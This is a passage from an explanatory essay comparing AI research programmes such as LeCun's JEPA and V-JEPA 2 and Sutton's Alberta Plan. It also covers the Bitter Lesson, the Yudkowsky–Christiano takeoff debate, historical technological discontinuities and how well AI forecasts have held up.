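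Researchers at Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, applied the idea to still images in I-JEPA (2023). The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that I-JEPA used computing power much more efficiently than methods that reconstruct missing pixels. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, which learned from video by predicting descriptions of hidden regions. V-JEPA beat earlier video-trained models at recognising actions, even though the researchers did not adjust its weights for each test.

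In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) then trained a larger version on more than a million hours of video. The model correctly classified 77.3 per cent of the clips in Something-Something v2, a test that depends on understanding motion. On Epic-Kitchens-100, where a program gets five guesses at what a person in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7, 44 per cent better than the previous best (about 27.6).

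The gains over V-JEPA came in small steps. The starting network averaged 84.2 per cent on six tests. Using 11 times as many videos added 1.0 points, a network more than three times as large added 1.5, longer training added 0.8, and sharper and longer clips added the remaining 0.7.

For the robot experiment, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video and a record of the arm's movements. This system, V-JEPA 2-AC, picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It has rough counterparts to most of LeCun's modules.

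| Module in the 2022 paper | Counterpart in V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|
| Perception | The V-JEPA 2 encoder |
| World model | A transformer with 300 million weights that predicts a description of the next frame |
| Actor | A search over possible arm movements |
| Cost | A comparison with a picture of the goal |
| Short-term memory | The earlier frames and movements in the transformer's input |
| Configurator | None; people supplied the subgoals |

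LeCun also called the configurator "the most mysterious" module and did not specify how it would find subgoals. He proposed a hierarchy of JEPAs in which higher levels would make more abstract predictions over longer periods, but V-JEPA 2-AC predicts one frame at a time. V-JEPA 2's training formula also has no z, so the model would predict a single future for a car at a fork. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that predicts a range of outcomes, and reports finding no earlier JEPA that did this formally.

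The researchers also departed from LeCun's advice on collapse. He had favoured maximising the information in the descriptions. V-JEPA 2 instead takes its targets from a second copy of the encoder. Training cannot adjust this copy directly, and its weights are a running average of the first copy's. *Human-JEPA* (2026) reports that LeJEPA (2025) and *LeWorldModel* (2026) use a simpler safeguard, a rule about how the descriptions should be distributed.

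V-JEPA 2 has a lot in common with the language models LeCun criticizes. Its encoder and predictor are transformers, and it uses a version of the rotary position markers that improved efficiency in language models. It also needs a language model to answer questions about videos. Astral Codex Ten places LeCun's disagreement fairly late in AI's family tree, since he thinks the first general intelligence may well come from deep learning, but not from language models.

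### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI, in Paris. Fortune (2025) quotes his announcement that the company would continue the research programme he had pursued at Meta and New York University. In March 2026, when AMI was less than three months old, it raised $1.03 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts its value at $3.5 billion before the investment and lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the investors. AMI raised about as much in that round as DARPA spent on Strategic Computing over ten years, without adjusting for inflation.

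AMI has produced little so far, and its backers did not expect more. The encyclopaedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* describes a research organisation that will probably have nothing to sell for about five years. AMI's first partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Rabbat, an AMI vice-president who had worked on V-JEPA 2, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase". Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported the choice of what a JEPA predicts, but also showed that current models were brittle.

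### What LeCun expected language models to lack

In 2022 LeCun argued that larger language models would not reach human-level intelligence. He wrote that they could do only very limited reasoning and that it was "essentially impossible" to give them a goal on the spot.

LeCun was wrong about what language models would become. People now give agents a goal in a sentence, and the agents can pursue it for days, as they did on the nanoGPT speedrun. He thought a model needed abstract internal variables to search among possible plans, but reasoning models do much of that searching in writing. He was right that scale alone was not enough, since reasoning models also needed reinforcement learning, but they did not need a replacement for the transformer.

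LeCun's other claim was that language models have shallow common sense, because people never write down much of what they know about the physical world. This is harder to check. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) that language models still make many mistakes when reasoning about maps or physical scenes. The same article describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on directions for New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, as if it had learned the directions without learning the map. The experiment illustrates LeCun's point well, but a network trained only on taxi directions is weak evidence about the much larger models of late 2026.

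Mitchell does not clearly endorse LeCun either. She complains that people now use "world model" as a label for whatever present AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model should contain or whether it would produce general intelligence.

AMI's position is narrower than LeCun's was in 2022. In a March 2026 statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company called generative models "astonishingly successful" at language but objected to their use on data from cameras and other sensors. LeCun has conceded less, and Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reported in July that he still considered language models a dead end. He also says he cannot imagine a truly intelligent agent that does not foresee the consequences of its actions.

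A programming agent can often manage with little foresight, because it can run the code, read the error message and try again. A car cannot safely learn to avoid cliffs by trial and error. LeCun's case is therefore strongest for machines whose mistakes do serious damage, and he also has the most competition there. Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs builds explorable virtual environments, and other groups train models to generate future video and use it to control robots. Assran and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the video generators had produced only limited results on real robots, though they were assessing a competing approach.

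### The twelve steps of the Alberta Plan

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps for the following five to ten years. The three want an agent that learns continually from what it senses, what it does and how much reward it gets. It would have no separate training phase and no training set of examples, because people have to prepare them and the supply of examples does not grow with computing power.

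| Steps | What the researchers want to build |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A learner that never stops, first with fixed inputs and then with new features it makes from them |
| 3–4 | The same for predicting future signals, then for choosing actions |
| 5–6 | The same for tasks that have no end, judged by average reward |
| 7 and 9 | Planning with a model of the world, and deciding what to plan about |
| 8 | A first complete prototype, which looks only one time step ahead in its model |
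| 10 | A second prototype, which sets its own subtasks |
| 11 | Oak, which also discards subtasks and features that prove useless |
| 12 | An agent that makes another agent, or a person, more capable |

Step 1 uses the ordinary rule for updating weights in one of its simplest forms:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × input

Suppose the error is 2 and the input is 1. A step size of 0.5 changes the weight by 1, while a step size of 0.001 changes it by only 0.002. Sutton and colleagues want the program to learn from experience a separate step size for every weight. Weights that hold settled knowledge would then barely change when the program learns something new, and the others could adapt quickly. The plan lists Adam and RMSprop, which already adjust the step size for each weight, among the existing methods to build on.

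The later steps deal with thinking on a larger scale. Suppose a kitchen robot has a feature that is high whenever it is holding a cup. In step 10 the robot would make holding a cup a subtask, learn to pick up cups, learn to predict what happens when it does, and use that prediction in planning. It could then plan to pick up the cup and fill it without considering each finger movement. In Oak, if picking up cups never helped with any plan, the robot would drop the subtask and try another.

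Sutton says step 2 is still unsolved. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that continual deep learning was almost the most important step because it "unlocks everything else", and that he hoped to achieve it within a couple of years. Sutton and colleagues expected people to take the steps out of order, and some people had already made progress on complete systems by 2022. In a 2025 talk about Oak, Sutton rated its parts from "Seems done" to "Lots of ideas, but no specific proposal", according to notes by galtay, who attended.

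The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. If a network updates all its weights after each new example, the changes damage what it has already learned. Sutton's remedy combines separate step sizes with continual backpropagation, a method he and his colleagues published in Nature. An ordinary network has random weights only at the start, and training gradually reduces their variety. Continual backpropagation keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training tests whether they are useful.

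In 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed, a former student, left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in Toronto. They want to run a network with a trillion weights on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible today, because the memory alone would probably use more than that. Sutton answers that if the energy efficiency of computers doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts now would be good enough.

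### Sutton's case against language models

Richard Sutton's main objection, as summed up in a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, is that language models cannot learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will be enough. He points out that a model's weights stay the same however many people talk to it.

This is still largely true of the models people use in late 2026, with some exceptions. Javed mentions Cursor, a programming tool whose makers update a model using data from many users at once. Training on such large batches reduces forgetting, but it does not let one person teach the model something only that person needs.

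The fixed weights have done less harm than Sutton's argument suggests. A model can use whatever is in its input, including notes from earlier work, and the speedrun agents kept improving their programs this way. When Sonya Huang raised this kind of learning in the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton replied that it leaves out the formation of new concepts, which happens in the weights. Javed gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet, and it is doubtful that anyone could learn that from notes.

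Sutton and Javed also reject *synthetic data*, examples that a program generates to supplement human writing. They argue that the real world is far more complicated than any simulation, and that people have to decide which synthetic data are good. Huang objected that some self-driving companies had trained mainly in simulation with good results. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulations whenever the real world differed, and that he would rather the agent made the corrections itself. His objection to this extra work is reasonable, but it implies that training in simulation can work.

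In June 2026 Sutton went further and argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own output, as The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports. That conclusion is wrong as it stands, because language models now prove new theorems. Sutton attributes the success in mathematics to known rules and to proof-checking programs that can test each step. He thinks AI cannot yet learn a model of an unfamiliar world and then plan with it.

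He told Sequoia that he knew of no instance of this in the field, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. Javed immediately qualified the claim, saying that existing systems predict the next moment and do not plan with abstractions they have discovered for themselves. V-JEPA 2-AC looks like a counterexample to the original claim, since it learned to predict the results of a robot's movements and used the predictions to plan. It is consistent with the qualified claim, however, because people supplied its subgoals.

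Sutton thinks more highly of language models than "dead end" suggests. He calls them an "amazing scientific breakthrough" that nobody anticipated, and estimates that the skilful use of language makes up a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

### Grand plans or directions

LeCun described the parts of the final machine in some detail but set no stages or dates. Sutton and colleagues gave stages and a period of years, but wrote that "All research plans are suspect and provisional". Neither is a grand plan in the way Apollo was, though LeCun's programme has run like a directed project. Researchers have kept its target while changing how they prevent collapse and postponing z.

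The Alberta Plan is closer to Japan's Fifth Generation. The Alberta researchers expect to revise the steps but want the underlying vision to stay fairly stable, much as ICOT revised its stages and kept logic programming. If it turns out that agents learn best by starting with a large collection of human writing and then learning from experience, revising individual steps, such as step 7, will not help. But the researchers have an advantage over ICOT because they are working on simple versions of each problem and have not committed to special hardware.

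The two plans also conflict, so the success of one would not show that the other is right. LeCun trains on recorded video, freezes the encoder and thinks reward should play a fairly minor role. Sutton and colleagues reject special training periods and define the agent's whole purpose as maximising reward.

The two plans also differ in how soon they can show progress. Researchers could score each JEPA system on an existing video test and see small improvements along the way. Javed thinks results on the Oak route will almost certainly "get worse before they get better", as in Stanley and Lehman's maze, and says that large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that. But someone would say the same about a method that was never going to work, and a low score can't show whether a method will eventually succeed.

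### Results that would settle it

The most convincing evidence for LeCun's plan would be a robot that completes long, unfamiliar tasks and chooses its own subgoals. It would have to do better than robots controlled by language models or video generators, given similar amounts of robot data and computing power. Higher scores at recognising actions would add little, because recognising actions does not test the configurator or long-term planning.

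To support his approach, Sutton needs an agent that learns new skills from a single stream of experience for months and keeps the old ones. The fair comparison is with a language model that has good notes and that its makers retrain from time to time, given the same computing budget. The Alberta Plan's timeframe ends between 2027 and 2032.

Even if step 2 of the Alberta Plan clearly succeeds, it might improve language models, which it was supposed to replace. Javed says his and Sutton's learning algorithms could train a new language model from scratch, one that would go on learning without forgetting. If that works, the laboratories he criticises could adopt the method.

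## Predicting which approach will win

Three years before the Alberta Plan, Sutton (2019) offered a rule in *The Bitter Lesson* for predicting which approaches to AI will succeed. He concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The two methods he had in mind were search, in which a program tries many possibilities, and learning.

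Computing power changes little during a single project, so researchers usually treat it as fixed. The quickest way to a better result is then to build in what people already know about the problem. According to Sutton, this always helps at first, but the gains later level off while computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose expert knowledge lets a program match its rival with a tenth of the compute, and the cost of compute halves every 18 months. The rival will catch up in about five years if it alone can make good use of more compute.

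Sutton draws his examples from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, trained neural networks replaced programs that researchers had written to look for edges and simple solid shapes.

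### How much human design remains in the winners

Sutton admits that vision networks still contain some human knowledge, including convolution. Other winning systems contain more. The 1997 chess program scored positions with a formula that experts had refined. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its designers supplied the rules of Go, the tree search and the residual connections. People also choose the training data for language models, and in Patel and Han's experiment, better data choices saved more compute than better model designs did.

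Sutton can reply that these are ways of learning and searching, and that he objects only to building in conclusions. Later work also supports him on convolution, since V-JEPA 2 recognises actions in video with transformers. But it is hard to tell in advance whether an idea is a method or a conclusion.

DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that compute and general methods have kept winning, and asks which kinds of problems this holds for. AlphaFold 2 may be a borderline case. It learned from examples, but laboratories had measured a limited number of protein structures and DeepMind could not generate more by self-play. Its researchers designed the network around what biologists knew about related proteins. Human knowledge probably stays useful for longer where data are scarce and expensive.

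A bigger problem is that the rule excludes some candidates but doesn't help a forecaster choose among the rest. In 1995 it would have counted against Cyc, but it would not have helped anyone choose between support vector machines and neural networks, since both learned from data. In 2016 it could not have separated LSTMs from convolutional translators or from a network built on attention. It also doesn't predict when an approach will win. Today the companies that scale language models can appeal to the rule, and so can Sutton, who thinks those models depend too much on human writing.

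### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Forecasters also disagree about whether the winning approach will arrive gradually. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and each invention helps with the next. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to produce a machine that could think generally. The machine would then use more compute and its own work on AI to far surpass people within a few hours to a few years.

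Hanson also predicted that the first human-level machines would be software copies of human brains. That now looks unlikely, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Yudkowsky admitted in 2021 that he had been wrong too, because events since 2015 had differed from Hanson's expectations even more than his own expectations had.

The history of language models partly supports both men. Two changes account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, which is roughly what you would expect if progress came from a few insights. But thousands of people contributed chips, software, filtered text and small refinements, and the models became useful over several years. Neither man's account of how AI would develop centred on training a network to continue ordinary text.

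### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training from human feedback, revived the case for gradual change in 2018. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a four-year doubling, which requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, would be extraordinary.

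He reasons that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one. That one would still be very valuable, so companies would already be using it and investing heavily in improving it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the effect. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas had done a tenth as much business. He also gave the example of nuclear piles, which can be almost identical in design but behave very differently. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, about one remains after 10,000 generations for every 22,000 at the start, but if it leads to 1.001, the number grows about 22,000 times.

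Yudkowsky also argued from evolution that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans build spacecraft. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could greatly increase that ability. AI companies do select for usefulness, he said, so they would find such a change early. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a small change in design can produce very general intelligence.

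Much of their argument about AI itself concerned AlphaGo. Yudkowsky thought it had broken the trend with very little new technology. Christiano thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress, and in a further exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky he attributed it to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. When a large laboratory enters a field of lone programmers, it can find big improvements that nobody had been able to afford. He expected the easy gains to be gone in fields where many laboratories already compete.

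That fits Brundage's account of Go, but the Chinchilla correction is a problem for it. For two years, some of the best-funded laboratories missed an improvement equivalent to having several times as much compute. Competition therefore doesn't guarantee that someone has already found the large gains.

The two men were less far apart than the argument suggests, because Christiano still gave a sudden takeoff a probability of about a third.

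### Which of these predictions have been tested

| Prediction from 2021 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Christiano: coding assistants improve steadily, with income starting below $10 million a year and then doubling yearly | They improved through many releases, but income grew far faster |
| Christiano: investment in AI rises rapidly | It did |
| Christiano: Nvidia's high markup on its chips erodes | Nvidia was still extremely profitable in late 2026 |
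| Christiano: world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Neither has happened |
| An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky at least 16% | It happened in July 2025 |

Christiano offered his income figures for coding assistants only as a rough guess. Ten million dollars doubled five times is $320 million, about half a per cent of what Anthropic alone was earning by September 2026. He was right that the assistants would improve gradually, but he badly underestimated how fast their income would grow. Yudkowsky is harder to score because he said he would have no right to be very surprised if coding assistants either stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano complained that someone who predicts so little in advance should not claim that events proved him right.

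The mathematics forecast is the clearest test. In the 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability (log₂ 2 is 1). If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 per cent and Yudkowsky had given it 84. A commenter later reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

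Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automatic proof and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

The discussion under the bet shows that predicting a date is different from predicting a method. Several commenters expected specialised tools to do much of the work. One former olympiad medallist thought existing algebra programs could already solve most of the geometry problems. But the OpenAI system that reached gold standard was a general reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*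 reports that Google DeepMind also reached gold that month, with a somewhat different approach.

### Jumps in 37 technological trends

Both sides drew on the history of other technologies, and each could find examples that supported its view. AI Impacts tried to be more systematic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search for sudden jumps in 37 trends, though the post's summary counts 38.

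The researchers extended each trend either in a straight line or at a steady percentage rate, then calculated how many years of earlier progress a new result was worth. A *large* discontinuity is worth more than 100 years. A *robust* one, in Grace's judgement, lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

Nuclear weapons illustrate the calculation. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from about 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, which is two doublings at 500 years each. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That was another 11 doublings, equal to more than 5,500 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the earlier trend had been a straight line, the same jump would equal about three million years of progress.

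Ten events qualified as both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships |
| Two transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Time to send a short message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Highest altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
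| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction |

Of the trends, 32 per cent had at least one such jump, and large robust jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. Those figures don't apply directly to AI, because the project began with a list of cases that looked abrupt, which Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, invited readers to extend. Grace therefore treats 32 per cent as an upper limit for an ordinary trend. The sample is also lopsided, since four of the ten events come from three measures of speed across the Atlantic.

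On average, each trend had one large robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, a single trend would have about a 1 per cent chance of such a jump in a decade. But most of the jumps came after 1800, when progress was faster and records were better, so the rate for a modern technology may be higher.

The size of a jump also depends on which trend the researchers chose to extend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating trend in warship size. It was also a commercial failure. Its owners never filled its holds and sold it after years of losses.

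Transatlantic flight is more instructive for AI, because gradual improvements in aircraft produced a jump in crossing speed, the measure that travellers cared about. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, which ocean liners did not average until 1909, but it could travel only hundreds of feet. Aircraft then improved in both speed and range, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. By then it was about four times as fast as the best liner.

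Trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting smaller and doubtful ones, while other trends averaged 0.7. An AI benchmark is probably more like a single feature than a measure of overall usefulness, so sudden rises on benchmarks are weak evidence of a jump in AI as a whole.

The survey covered only two AI trends and found no substantial jump in either. AlexNet was a few years ahead of a very short trend, and chess programs improved so steadily that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stood out. Grace also noticed that jumps and changes in growth rate go together. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a sign that the old trend no longer applies.

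None of this shows which method will win. Nuclear weapons and the new superconductor depended on new science, while the *Great Eastern* was mainly a much bigger ship.

### When the next big change might come

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2026 how long the field might wait for another change as large as the transformer. The estimate uses *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again:

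chance of waiting longer than t = a / (a + t)

Here a is the time since the last comparable advance. The formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances, so the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The remaining wait is longer than t only if that share is less than a / (a + t), which has probability a / (a + t).

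The chance that the advance comes within t years is t / (a + t). This equals one quarter when t = a / 3.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander used these figures against people who think general intelligence is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He argued that even they should allow a 25 per cent chance of getting it in three to five years.

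The result depends heavily on which events count. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If the missing advance is only as big as reasoning models, it has an estimated 25 per cent chance of arriving within eight months, but if it has to be as basic as the neural network itself, from the 1950s, reaching the same chance takes more than 20 years. The dates are also debatable. The 5.3 years become 4.7 if deep learning began with AlexNet in 2012, and 13 if it began with the backpropagation paper of 1986.

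The choice of formula matters much less for short waits than for long ones. If advances came at random at a constant average rate of one every nine years, the chance of one within three years would be 28 per cent, close to Alexander's 25 per cent. The chance of waiting more than 27 years would be only 5 per cent at a constant rate, but 25 per cent under Lindy's law.

Both assume that comparable advances will keep coming. To the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made, Alexander replies that a growing number of researchers usually offsets this. AI systems are also beginning to do research, so he thinks Lindy's law overestimates the wait. That is reasonable, but his list of landmarks includes only those that led to language models and omits changes of method that led nowhere. A forecaster in 2026 cannot tell whether the next change will lead anywhere. If there is an even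 chance that the next big advance is the one general intelligence needs, the 25 per cent falls to about 12 per cent.

The advance may also have happened already. In June 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate German, and few people would have recognized it as the start of a major advance.

### How good the forecasts have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions about AI progress with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world politics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

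| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
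| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how steady progress appears in test scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who expects the same gain in percentage points each time will predict far too little progress.

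The comparison is not a neutral sample, because Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in 2025 that general intelligence might arrive by 2030. It does include forecasts that overestimated progress, and his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading laboratories by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or total economic output by now.

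Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. They overestimated the score on a programming test (they forecast 88, and the result was 80.9) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (they forecast 62, and the result was 82). They expected three leading companies to have a combined revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. Benchmark scores had a visible trend and a ceiling at 100, which makes them easier to predict than sales.

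Older records are mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged the overall result "just right". According to Planned Obsolescence, language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both can be true because an average over many tasks can hide large errors on one of them. When Asterisk looked back, AI could write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and for 2018 to 2025 it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That tally is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were.

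### Predicting the pace without the method

Nearly all of these forecasts are about how good AI will be, which someone can predict correctly without knowing how it will work. Yamashita's forecast for computer Go, for example, was off by only about a year and did not depend on deep networks. Hinton backed the right method for decades but could not have given a date for when it would succeed.

Trends in performance often continue when the method changes, so a trend can help predict the pace of progress without helping researchers choose a research programme. In 2014, for example, extrapolating translation scores would not have shown researchers whether to keep the phrase table, the list of phrase translations used by statistical systems.

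Todd did forecast that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: training on text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software that lets models act as agents. So far they have. But all four existed when he wrote, and it is easier to predict that a successful method will keep working than to predict what will replace it.

### Where to put research money

Someone who thinks progress comes from small steps has good reason to put most of the money into the leading method. Each improvement builds on the last, and scaling laws make some of the returns predictable. The risk is that a different method replaces it, as neural networks replaced phrase tables in machine translation.

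Someone who expects a sudden advance from outside the current approach should fund several projects. If ten independent projects each have a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. In practice projects are rarely independent, as DARPA found with its two expert-system contractors. Dividing the money can also leave every project too small to show what its approach can do.

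Sutton's rule helps a little, because a sponsor can use it to turn down methods that have no way to use ten times more compute. But JEPA, Oak and language models all pass that test in principle, and so do many ideas that will fail.

A better guide may be how fast a method's error falls with more compute. Suppose the leading method has an error of 20 per cent, which falls by a twentieth with each doubling of compute. A rival has an error of 30 per cent, which falls by a tenth. The rival has the higher error in small tests, but it catches up after seven or eight doublings, or about 180 times the compute. A laboratory that compares the two only at one small size will pick the method that does worse at large scale.

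Small experiments measure those rates poorly. If the rival's error falls by 7 per cent per doubling instead of 10, it needs 19 doublings, or about half a million times the compute. That could turn a project planned for next year into one that nobody will ever fund. Small tests are still the only affordable way to examine most ideas, and they did show the transformer's advantage. It makes sense to run promising ideas at several sizes before rejecting them, and to repeat the test at a larger size before spending a great deal.

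### Preparing for a change of method

Alexander thinks laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have. Progress would then resume at about the old rate, without a long delay to scale up, because the computers already exist. On this view, the best way to prepare is to extrapolate present trends and not worry much about which method will continue them.

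That works only if somebody has developed the proposals far enough to try. The narrowing of research that Koch and Peterson describe makes this less likely. A new method might also run poorly on chips designed for transformers.

How suddenly a change comes also affects what governments and safety researchers can do. If it is gradual, as Astral Codex Ten explains in its summary of the debate with Christiano, people can test weaker systems first and governments have time to respond. If it is sudden, safety methods have to be ready beforehand. People who wait for weaker systems may get too little warning, while those who prepare early may spend years on methods for machines that nobody builds.

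The Atlantic crossing suggests tracking rival technologies as well as the current record. In 1910 only steamships appeared in the record for crossing times, but anyone following the range of aircraft could see that they would eventually cross the ocean. In AI, this would mean tracking each rival method by measures suited to it, such as how far ahead a robot can plan or how much a network can learn without forgetting. But most rivals never succeed, and their early progress can look just as promising as that of the ones that do.
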